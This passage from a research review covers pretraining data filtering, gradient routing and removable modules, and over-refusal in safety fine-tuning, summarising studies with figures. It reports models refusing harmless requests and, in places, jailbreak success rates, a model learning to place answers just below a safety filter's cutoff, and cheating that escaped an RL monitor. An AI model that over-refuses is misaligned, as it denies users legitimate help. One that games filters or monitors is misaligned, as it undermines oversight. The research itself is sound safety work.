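The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded at four tasks out of five and did better than its predecessor. The higher failure rate is a small obstacle for an attacker who can try several times. The result fits the suspicion that hacking is hard to separate from programming, but a filter that missed a lot of relevant text would give the same result. Without the acceptance rate and a comparison of harmless programming ability with and without the filter, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right or how much harmless ability was lost.

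Other developers treat the question as open. Thinking Machines says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that one of its research aims is to find out whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence at all.

### Separate models for vetted users

The main objection to filtering dangerous knowledge is that much of it is dual-use. People who study dangerous viruses to stop them far outnumber those who want to spread them, and a filter makes the model less useful to both groups. The filter may harm the researchers more if attackers can get the same knowledge from another developer's model.

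One reply is that a developer can offer different models to different users. Most people never ask for advanced virology, so the developer could give them a model trained on filtered data. It could then train a copy further on the removed documents and offer that copy only to people who register and pass a check, such as biologists at known institutions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement. Since a filtered model can use what it reads in the prompt, the developer could connect it to a database of dual-use papers only when a trusted user is logged in.

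We don't know whether a specialist copy would be good enough. In the protein models, $80 of fine-tuning restored what the filter had removed, which makes the filter less secure but suggests that a specialist copy could work. In the language models, training on 305 million tokens of hazardous papers didn't close the gap, so a vetted virologist might get a model still worse than one trained on everything from the start. Training a second model from scratch would avoid that problem but could double the cost. The database costs little, but a model that can look up a paper may still lack the background to judge it.

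Vetting strict enough to stop a determined impostor will also turn away some legitimate students, doctors and researchers at little-known institutions. And the plan works only while the developer keeps the specialist model private. The developer can publish the filtered model's weights, but if it publishes the specialist model's weights, it can no longer choose who uses that model.

Where vetting works, the public model should have a stricter cutoff. A false positive then does less harm, because the specialists who would miss the document can get it elsewhere, while a false negative is as dangerous as before.

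## Labelling documents, sentences or words, and what wrong labels do

O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter discarded a whole document if it contained two listed terms, regardless of the document's length. Removing only the passages around those terms would have kept much more of the harmless science.

Suppose an article has 1,000 words in 50 sentences of equal length, and four of the sentences contain ten objectionable words each. With a classifier that makes no mistakes, the developer has these options:

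| Decision | Harmless words lost | Objectionable words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the whole article | 0 | 40 |
| Reject the whole article | 960 | 0 |
| Reject the four sentences | 40 | 0 |
| Reject the 40 words | 0 | 0 |

If the article's harm score is its share of objectionable words, 4%, a cutoff of 3% rejects the whole article and a cutoff of 5% accepts all of it. By the cost rule, rejecting the article is worthwhile only if keeping an objectionable word is more than 24 times as bad as losing a harmless one (960 harmless words divided by 40 objectionable ones). For the four sentences the ratio is 1, so rejecting them is worthwhile only if keeping an objectionable word is worse than losing a harmless one.

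Sentence labels work well here because the objectionable words are close together. If they were spread over 40 sentences, one in each, rejecting those sentences would also discard 760 harmless words.

Labelling single words is the most precise option, but in a 1,000-word document the classifier makes 1,000 decisions instead of one, and each can be wrong. Suppose 40 of the words are objectionable. If the classifier misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless words, filtering leaves 4 objectionable words in the document and removes about 19 harmless ones. The classifier also needs context, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term.

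### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford compared document and token labels in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models that small know too little about weapons to test, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Radford had already seen a model learn from fragments when GPT-2, which he and colleagues trained on English documents in 2019, picked up some basic French from stray phrases in them.

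Few datasets have a label for every token, so Rathi and Radford made their own:

1. They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activations into thousands of separate features, for Google's Gemma 2 9B.
2. One language model described each feature in words, and another judged whether the description was medical. After discarding unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical features.
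3. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above average).
4. They extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one of the features was active at all, and repeated this until nothing changed.

The last step lets the label cover all of "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter". Running this procedure on the whole training set would have cost too much, so the researchers used it to label 8.2 million tokens and trained a small classifier on those. The classifier combines a model that reads forwards with one that reads backwards, so it can use the context on both sides of a token.

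They then tried two ways of filtering tokens. With masking, the model reads a medical token as context for later words but doesn't learn to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something about the words it reads.

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes masking as a way to train a model that understands risky text without learning to write it. This is more useful for insults than for weapons knowledge, because understanding weapons is itself dangerous.

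### What token filtering gained

Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters with cutoffs that filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Token filtering was consistently more selective than document filtering, giving a lower loss on biology for the same loss on medical text.

The distribution of medical text in the training data helps explain this. Only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. The other 40% contained some medical text but were at most a tenth medical, so a document filter must either keep that text or remove a lot of other text with it. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

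The researchers measured the filters' effect on medical knowledge as a compute slowdown. This is the computation used to train a filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest model, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the ranking. When developers scale model and data together, computation grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used about 900 times as much as the smallest. One seven-thousandth of the largest model's computation is far less than the smallest model used, so the estimate probably depends on extending the curve beyond the models tested. Measuring loss also makes token filtering look more effective than it is, because token-filtered models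 were never trained to predict medical words.

The researchers therefore tested the largest models on questions too. On two medical exams, all the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects. The methods differed more on written answers to health questions. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model correctly mentioned contaminated food but named the wrong causes, while the model trained with masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

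*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same medical task, with models of up to about one billion parameters, and found more modest results. At the largest size, with both filters removing 20% of tokens, token removal raised the loss on medical questions by 3.04, against 1.27 for document filtering. It also raised the loss on biology questions by 1.01, against 0.44. Both increases were about 2.3 times those from document filtering, so at this one setting token removal looks stronger but not clearly more selective. A fair test of selectivity would compare biology losses at equal medical loss, as Rathi and Radford did.

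Glarou and Jaggi also measured how much more training on medical papers each filtered model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Models trained with token removal needed 1.3 to 2.2 times as much as those trained with document filtering, depending on model size. In Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models, they needed almost nine times as much. Even so, the largest token-filtered model in the newer study caught up after 230,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels. A 7,000-fold slowdown in learning from filtered data therefore doesn't mean an attacker with the right data needs close to 7,000 times the effort.

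### Why the classifier with the better score made the worse filter

Rathi and Radford's document classifier had an F1 of 0.941, and their token classifier had 0.894. These scores aren't comparable, because the first measures agreement with Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts on whole documents and the second measures agreement with the sparse autoencoder's labels. The autoencoder's labels contain errors, so even a token classifier that was always right would have scored below 1.

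The scores also use different units. A document classifier gets full credit for flagging a document that is half medical, and its F1 doesn't reflect the harmless half that the filter also removes. Its precision on that document would be only about 50% if measured in tokens.

F1 is more useful for comparing classifiers that label the same unit. When Rathi and Radford set several token classifiers to flag 20% of tokens each, the more accurate ones generally made better filters.

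### Flipping labels on purpose

To see how much wrong labels matter, Rathi and Radford took the token classifier's output and randomly flipped some of the labels, from medical to harmless and the reverse. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. If its accuracy is *a* and the chance of a flip is *r*, the new error rate is

1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

The last term is there because flipping a wrong label makes it right. With *a* at 0.89, flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Flipping half of them raises it to 50%, which makes the labels worthless.

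When the error rate was low, a small increase made the filter much less effective, but when it was already high, further errors changed little. This is probably because a model learns most from its first examples of a subject. For example, if the share of medical tokens that gets through the filter rises from 1% to 2%, the model trains on twice as much medical text, while a rise from 50% to 51% gives it only 2% more.

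The timing of the leak also matters. Rathi and Radford let all the medical text through for the first 40% of training and masked it after that. This filter was about a tenth as effective as one that ran from the start.

Real classifiers make systematic mistakes. A classifier trained without examples from a particular branch of medicine may miss nearly all of it, and the model could then learn that branch properly. Randomly flipped labels let through scattered medical words, and the model probably learns less from these than from the same number of words in complete paragraphs.

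Wrong labels do less harm a step earlier, in the examples used to train the classifier. Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its sentence or document, and the resulting token classifiers were only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. They also trained a large classifier on the output of a much smaller, less accurate one. The large classifier did better than the small one on tokens but worse on documents. A developer who has only document labels may therefore be able to filter by token.

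### Rescuing a poor classifier with a strict cutoff

Rathi and Radford argue that a developer with a poor classifier can compensate with a very strict cutoff and a larger model. If, for example, the cutoff removed 99% of the medical text and 45% of everything else, the model would have a hundredth of the medical text to learn from but more than half of the rest. A large enough model can learn most harmless subjects from that.

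They tested this using masking, with several cutoffs and models of up to 521 million parameters. As the models grew, those trained with stricter cutoffs came closer to the goal of knowing little about medicine but much about other subjects. But stricter filtering made models of a given size worse at everything. To recover the lost performance, the developer has to pay for a larger model and have enough text left after filtering to train it.

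The experiment only partly supports the argument, because it used the paper's best classifier, which ranks tokens well, at every cutoff. A poor classifier gives some medical text very low scores, and a cutoff low enough to catch that text could reject almost everything. Changing the cutoff also can't correct for the random flips, since a flipped label is no more likely than a correct one to have a borderline score. Lowering the cutoff works for a classifier that ranks text fairly well but gives many harmless tokens middling scores.

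### Teaching filtered models to refuse

A model that lacks medical knowledge may still answer medical questions, as the botulism example shows, so a developer may want it to refuse them. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse common health questions and to answer ordinary requests. They repeated the training three times and tested each model on new questions of both kinds.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained with masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned to distinguish health questions from ordinary requests poorly, and refused both almost equally often.

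Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model can solve this task by separating words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Token removal makes that difference sharp, while document filtering may blur it by leaving stray medical words in the accepted text. The form of the refusal also mattered, since the document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests when trained to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence.

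If this explanation is right, a filtered model should be poor at distinguishing one forbidden subject from another. Small models trained with token filtering were indeed much worse than unfiltered ones at telling apart text on neurology and text on infectious disease. A developer probably couldn't train such a model to discuss strokes but refuse questions about viruses.

### Training that tolerates missing labels

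Gradient routing is a training method meant to limit the damage from harmful text that the labels miss. Ordinary training uses each text to adjust every weight in the model. Gradient routing blocks some of those adjustments, so that text labelled unacceptable changes only a small reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained to write children's stories. They treated stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the total, as "unacceptable". When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of what the model knew about them than filtering did. When all of them were labelled, filtering was the hardest method to undo by retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories,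 and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

The method can work when some labels are missing because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. The reserved part of the network learns to predict the labelled text, so it also helps to predict similar unlabelled text. That leaves the rest of the network with fewer mistakes to learn from. In one test, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's activations. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

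They also routed 20 tokens such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine" in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the reserved part at first hurt the model's performance on ordinary text even more than on hazardous biology, so they repaired the model with some further training. After they then briefly retrained it on two hazardous documents, the loss on hazardous biology was 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the measurement barely changed the result.

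Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a less damaging version. It calculates all the adjustments as usual and then discards the ones it doesn't want, while the earlier method also distorted the adjustments it kept. What happens to a text depends on how confident the classifier is:

| Label | Reserved part | Rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently unacceptable | Learns | Takes part but doesn't learn |
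| Uncertain | Learns | Learns |
| Confidently acceptable | Switched off | Learns |

Switching off the reserved part for some acceptable text trains the rest of the network to work without it. A false positive still does about as much harm as in filtering, because removing the reserved part also removes whatever it learned from that text.

Shilov and colleagues first removed Spanish from a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. In one run, the labels missed 20% of it, or 144 million tokens. The finished model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the second number divided by the first leakage, which is 0.7% in this run. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition. In their largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when the labels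 missed up to 40% of the Spanish. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

They then varied recall and the false positive rate together, which covers both good and bad classifiers at any cutoff. Filtering matched the new method at removing Spanish only when recall was perfect. The new method had its greatest advantage at 40% to 80% recall, but it usually made the model somewhat worse at English. If leakage stays this low in large models, a false negative does much less harm with the new method than with a filter. A developer could then choose a more lenient cutoff and lose less harmless text.

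Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English, so the second test is more realistic. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. They compared their method with a lenient filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives the share of training compute that each method in effect wasted. A figure of 95% means that the model does no better on a subject than an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the compute.

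| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Shilov and colleagues' method | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures are negative because the filtered models used the freed compute to train on more general text. The new method beat the strict filter on both biology and the related sciences. Compared with the lenient filter, it cut the remaining biology knowledge from the equivalent of 5% of the compute to 1%, but raised the penalty on related sciences from 7% to 38%. That penalty might be acceptable for weapons, but it is high for a milder harm. The method was no harder to undo than strict filtering. Fine-tuning restored biology knowledge in 350 steps for both of those models and in 325 for the lenient filter's model.

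Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave each restricted subject its own removable module and trained models with up to 5 billion parameters. With complete labels, the results closely matched filtering. They then hid half of the labels when training models with 800 million parameters. The filtered model did as well on the restricted subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training, while the modular model did only as well as one 60% of the way through. Modules therefore limited restricted knowledge clearly better than filtering did, but a good deal of it remained.

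In that test and the one with Spanish, the missing labels were a random sample. This is the easy case for absorption because the labelled text resembles the text the labels missed. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing to fine-tuning larger models. The monitor always missed certain kinds of cheating, but the method still removed most of the missed cheating. Nobody has yet shown the same result for dangerous knowledge in a large model.

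Removable modules could also make it cheaper to offer separate models to vetted users. Roland and colleagues' modules cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language, and a developer can switch on any combination of them after a single training run. Shilov and colleagues' standard version is less suitable because its penalty on biology was 85% even before they deleted the reserved part, so it would have been a poor assistant for a biologist. A looser version reduced the penalty to 30%, but after deletion it kept more biology than either filter left.

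## Over-refusal: what "refuse" labels teach about harmless requests

In fine-tuning, a "refuse" label applies to the whole request, although most of the words in it may be harmless. The model can learn to associate those words with refusal, and then refuse harmless requests that contain them.

### How refusals spread

Suppose a training example pairs a refusal with a request for help making a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the request also contains the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls such harmless cues refusal triggers.

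To measure how training on refusals affects responses to harmless requests, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests without the harm. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to retrieve documents from a filing cabinet legally. They also made looser versions, the loosest of which asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused under 4% of the close versions and about 2% of the loosest. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of the close versions and 96% of the loosest. Adding ordinary helpful answers, with 80% of the weight in training, lowered those rates to 71% and 45%.

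Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread by looking at what a single training step does. Training on a harmful request *x* changes the model's weights so that a refusal of *x* becomes more likely. The same change also affects the model's reply to any other request *x*′, by an amount roughly proportional to

K(*x*′, *x*) = ∇z(*x*′) · ∇z(*x*)

Here ∇z(*x*) is the gradient for *x*, which lists how much the model's output would change if each weight changed slightly. If the replies to two requests depend on the same weights in the same way, K is large and a refusal learned for one carries over to the other. If they depend on different weights, K is close to zero. (For a real model, K is a large table of such products, and the researchers used its overall size. They looked only at the first token of the reply, which largely determines whether the model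 refuses.)

K was particularly high between harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, such as asking how to "terminate" people the user doesn't like and asking how to eliminate jobs at a company. Fine-tuning hardly changed this similarity, so the refusal rates for both kinds of request rose together. The model's probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form temporarily rose to about 10% during training. A refusal trigger is anything a harmless request shares with a harmful one that makes K large.

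Willingness to answer spreads in the same way. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on harmless instructions, and the models then complied with harmful requests more often. The models' internal activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but a general tendency to comply had grown stronger. Recognising harm and refusing to help are therefore partly separate abilities, and fine-tuning can weaken refusal while leaving recognition intact.

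### Tests for over-refusal

Developers have known about this trade-off since at least 2023. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues mixed refusals into ordinary fine-tuning data. According to Lu and colleagues, making refusals about 5% of the data was often enough for a model to respond safely to most harmful prompts. Meta's Llama 2 report, also from 2023, found that more safety data made unsafe answers rarer but refusals of harmless prompts more common. Lu and colleagues repeated Bianchi's method on newer models, using 1,000 refusals and 20,000 ordinary examples. The two larger models responded safely to over 90% of harmful prompts but refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

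XSTest, also from 2023, was the first test made specifically for this problem. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that the test pairs prompts like this with unsafe counterparts, so a model that reacts to keywords will fail. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 automatically generated prompts and a smaller set of hard ones. Across 32 models, those that were safer on harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer models, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The models refused 16.3% of harmless prompts related to hate and discrimination, but only 3.3% of those related to illegal activities.

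Current models rarely refuse the safe prompts in XSTest, but they refuse harmless requests more often in harder tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, screened six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, 6.2% to 32.8% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, and 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer test. Some of the OR-Bench refusals may be reasonable, because language models wrote and checked those prompts and may have let through some harmful ones.

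Specialists can face very different refusal rates from the average user. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts in May 2026. Each group of three prompts asked for the same task with targets of increasing biological risk, such as a human protein, a tuberculosis protein and a bacterial toxin. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which suggests that a standard safeguard around the model, rather than case-by-case reasoning, produced many of them.

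The models that refused most often weren't the best at judging which prompts to refuse. Weidener and colleagues measured this with Youden's J, the refusal rate on prompts that should be refused minus the refusal rate on prompts that should be answered. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting dual-use prompts. But J depends on which prompts the test says should be refused, and some of those labels are debatable. A protein that binds to a toxin might be part of an antidote, so refusing to help design one isn't clearly correct.

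### Changing the mix without moving the line

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (May 2026), Gupta, Shah and Zhang tested what happens when a developer changes the mix of labels without changing any individual label. They collected jailbreak prompts and had Llama 3 8B answer each one 64 times. They kept the prompts that had drawn both harmful and safe answers, then trained the model to give one of its own safe answers to each. For a second set of models, they alternated the same prompts, in the same order, with an equal number of harmless prompts that used the role-play and invented scenarios typical of jailbreaks.

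| Fine-tuning data | Successful jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless prompts shaped like jailbreaks | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 28–32% | 4.7% |
| Harmful prompts only | 2.1–3.1% | 74–84% | 32–36% |
| Harmful and harmless, 1:1 | 5.1–7.9% | 30–51% | 14–17% |

Training only on harmful prompts stopped most of the remaining jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a third of ordinary requests. The 1:1 mix more than halved those refusals but lost some of the protection against jailbreaks, and the model still refused ordinary requests over three times as often as the original model did. A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, did worse, refusing 52% to 72% of harmless prompts shaped like jailbreaks even with the 1:1 mix. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts may therefore be harder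 for small models to learn.

The value of the trade depends on how common jailbreaks are. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 requests are jailbreak attempts and the rest are plain harmless requests. For the models trained on the hardest prompts, adding the harmless half would allow about 30 more successful jailbreaks and prevent about 17,500 wrongful refusals. Leaving that half out would be worthwhile only if one successful jailbreak were more than 580 times as bad as one wrongful refusal. That may be true when a jailbreak produces help with weapons, but it is hardly true when it produces insults.

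The acceptance rate of the fine-tuning data rose from 0% to 50% between the last two rows of the table, but the line between harmful and harmless didn't move, because no prompt changed its label. The mixed models also trained on twice as many examples, but that can't explain the fall in refusals, since a model given the same amount of training on plain harmless prompts refused slightly more than the original.

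The choice of harmful prompts also mattered. Within the 1:1 mix, a model trained on the hardest half of the jailbreaks let 5.1% of attacks through, compared with 7.9% for a model trained on a random half. But it also refused about 50% of harmless prompts shaped like jailbreaks, while the model trained on the random half refused 30% to 40%. These results all come from one family of models, and Gupta and colleagues did not test any ratios between harmful-only and 1:1.

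### Which harmless examples count

The ratio of refused to answered training examples affects how often a model refuses harmless requests, but adjusting it isn't enough to solve the problem. Suppose a role-play opening appears in 90% of the refused examples and 1% of the answered ones, making it 90 times as common among refusals. With 20 answered examples for every refusal, Bayes' rule gives odds of 90 to 20, or 4.5 to 1, that a request with this opening ends in a refusal. A model that relied on the opening alone would therefore give a refusal a probability of 82%. With 100 answered examples per refusal, the probability would still be 47%.

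Now suppose the developer chooses harmless examples so that 90% of them also begin with role-play. The opening is then equally common under both labels, so the model has to separate the requests by some other difference, such as what the user is asking for. A few well-chosen examples can therefore help more than thousands of ordinary ones.

Xue and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned a model on the same harmful requests plus one of two sets of harmless ones. One set had about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The other had 248, made by removing the harm from the harmful training requests.

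| Harmless examples | Refusals: ordinary requests | Refusals: school mathematics | Refusals: hard OR-Bench prompts | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5% | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| 22,000 general ones | 57% | 96% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 248 matched ones | 21% | 1% | 59% | 8% |

With the general examples, the model refused nearly all school mathematics problems. The matched examples almost eliminated those refusals, but the model also refused fewer harmful requests. Every refusal rate in this experiment stayed above the original level, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below it. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which can misclassify partial answers.

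The examples have to closely match the harmful requests. With looser rewrites, the refusal rate on ordinary requests rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%. The ratio of labels among similar requests therefore matters more than the ratio in the whole dataset.

These experiments don't show what happens when a developer moves the line itself. A direct test would relabel some borderline requests from "refuse" to "answer" and change other examples to keep the totals equal. Without such a test, a developer whose model refuses too much can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether the policy is too strict or whether the harmless examples are too few or too unlike the harmful ones.

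### Pairs that share a topic

A policy may have to allow some requests about a topic and refuse others. A civics tutor, for example, should explain an election but might have to refuse to write propaganda about it. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model to make this distinction.

They first trained the model only on refusals, using about 40,000 harmful political requests. It then refused 85% of new ones, up from 9%. Its rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, although the training had covered only politics. But its refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%, an increase that the three safety tests alone would not have shown.

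The researchers then wrote harmless counterparts to some of the harmful requests, keeping the topic but changing the intent. For example, a request for targeted propaganda about an election might become a factual question about the same election. They tested the models on 1,539 new pairs. In a separate comparison, adding about 5,000 harmless counterparts to the training data cut refusals of harmless requests from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%.

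That is about 443 fewer wrongful refusals and 64 more harmful requests that the model didn't refuse, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. If only one in 100 requests near the line were harmful, the ratio would be nearly 700 to one.

In another comparison, the researchers replaced harmless answers written by a different model with ones that Qwen3-8B had written and a classifier had checked. Refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe answers rose modestly. Training on another model's answers may shift a model away from its usual way of responding, but the old and new data also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

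The evidence for pairs comes from one topic and mostly one model. The same procedure generated both the training and test pairs, and the researchers hadn't finished checking the two sets for near-duplicates. Pairs written by people could be harder.

Lu and colleagues used contrasting examples in a separate stage before safety fine-tuning. They trained the model to give harmful requests and harmless lookalikes different activations halfway through the network, without teaching it to answer or refuse either. This lowered K between the two groups, so refusals learned afterwards spread less. On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B answered 34% of harmless prompts after ordinary safety fine-tuning, 53% when the fine-tuning data also included harmless lookalikes, and 71% with the separate stage, which left its safety score almost unchanged. On Llama 3 8B, the share of harmless prompts answered rose from 59% to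 85%, but accuracy on a science test fell from 45% to 39%.

### The case against a two-valued label

Better examples help a model place requests on the correct side of a line, but some requests don't belong wholly on either side. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user might be preparing a legal show, doing a school project or building a bomb. With only two labels, the developer must choose between full instructions and no help.

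The label also depends on wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 for the electrical details of igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The model gave a full answer, with currents and components, when the question was phrased as an engineering problem, but refused when it was phrased as "tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although both versions asked for the same information.

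Scoring responses only as refusal or compliance hides the partial help that models already give. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models often hedged but still gave some help with dual-use biology prompts. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for explanations of the same topics. The models then always answered 263 of them. Their refusals depended much more on the kind of material requested than on the topic.

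Still, it is easier to recognise a refusal than to judge how harmful a partial answer is. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two language models used as judges produced measurements of over-refusal that correlated at 0.990, but their measurements of harmful compliance in borderline answers correlated at only 0.356. A developer who replaces the two labels with a graded score therefore relies on a measurement that judges agree on much less.

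One compromise is to leave the line where it is and improve the refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes steering a model's activations so that it still declines harmful requests but explains why and offers alternatives. This makes a wrongful refusal less frustrating, though the user still doesn't get the answer.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI used a method called safe-completions to train GPT-5 in 2025. In the fine-tuning stage, the model reads the safety policy and learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, two other models score the result. One gives a safety score *s* and the other a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

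*r* = *h* × *s*

A helpful refusal can earn a high *h*, so the model doesn't have to answer the question to get a reward. The following scores for four answers to the fireworks question are invented:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Some of the technical details | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| General principles and safety standards | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
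| A bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A "refuse" label would have favoured the last answer and an "answer" label the first, but the product favours the third. The policy changed as well. The test used to be whether a user wanted advice on wrongdoing, and it is now whether the answer would make the wrongdoing materially easier. The model should still refuse if a user states an intention to cause harm, even when the information is general.

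Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the rest. Safe answers also became more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, safety was about the same and helpfulness rose by roughly half a point.

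OpenAI also had people compare the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts, using their own judgement and without seeing its policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. GPT-5's unsafe answers on biological risks were also less serious than o3's, with 14.7% moderately or highly harmful compared with 42.7%, although those two models differ in much more than their safety training.

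The large gain on malicious prompts is little evidence about over-refusal, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, a refusal with safety information 2, and one with useful alternatives 3. A model can therefore gain two points while still refusing every request. The safe-completion model also gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illegal activity, a small exception to the safety results. Most of the scores came from OpenAI's automatic graders, which applied OpenAI's own policy.

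In its reply to the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 declined to give currents, battery types or failure probabilities, and recommended fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet. That is more useful than a bare refusal, but it still doesn't give a licensed technician the numbers they need. The method applies the line to what the answer contains rather than to the request, and someone still has to decide how much detail is too much.

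### Training away from a filter's uncertain zone

Many chat systems have a classifier that checks each answer before the user sees it. If a developer trains the model to avoid being blocked, it can learn to write answers that score just below the cutoff, where the classifier makes the most mistakes. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) proposes boundary guidance, which rewards the model for staying away from the cutoff on either side.

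A filter with the best possible cutoff does worst on answers that score exactly at the cutoff. This follows from setting the cutoff according to how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that the harm score is calibrated and that blocking a harmless answer is as bad as showing a harmful one. The filter should show an answer with a 10% chance of being harmful and block one with a 90% chance, and it will be wrong 10% of the time in each case. At 50%, which is the best cutoff here, it will be wrong half the time whether it shows the answer or blocks it. Ball and Haupt prove that the result holds more generally, provided that showing an answer never becomes more attractive as its score rises and blocking never becomes less so.

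Their reward for an answer with harm score *t* is

*R* = *u* + |*t* − 0.5|

where *u* is a separate score for usefulness. They trained four models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on a mix of jailbreaks, harmful questions and ordinary instructions. GPT-4.1 then judged what the user would see after filtering. Harmfulness fell in all four, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B, where 0 is harmless. Helpfulness rose slightly in two models and showed no significant change in the others. Since the judge gave blocked answers the lowest helpfulness score, this is indirect evidence that over-refusal didn't get worse, but Ball and Haupt didn't run a test such as XSTest.

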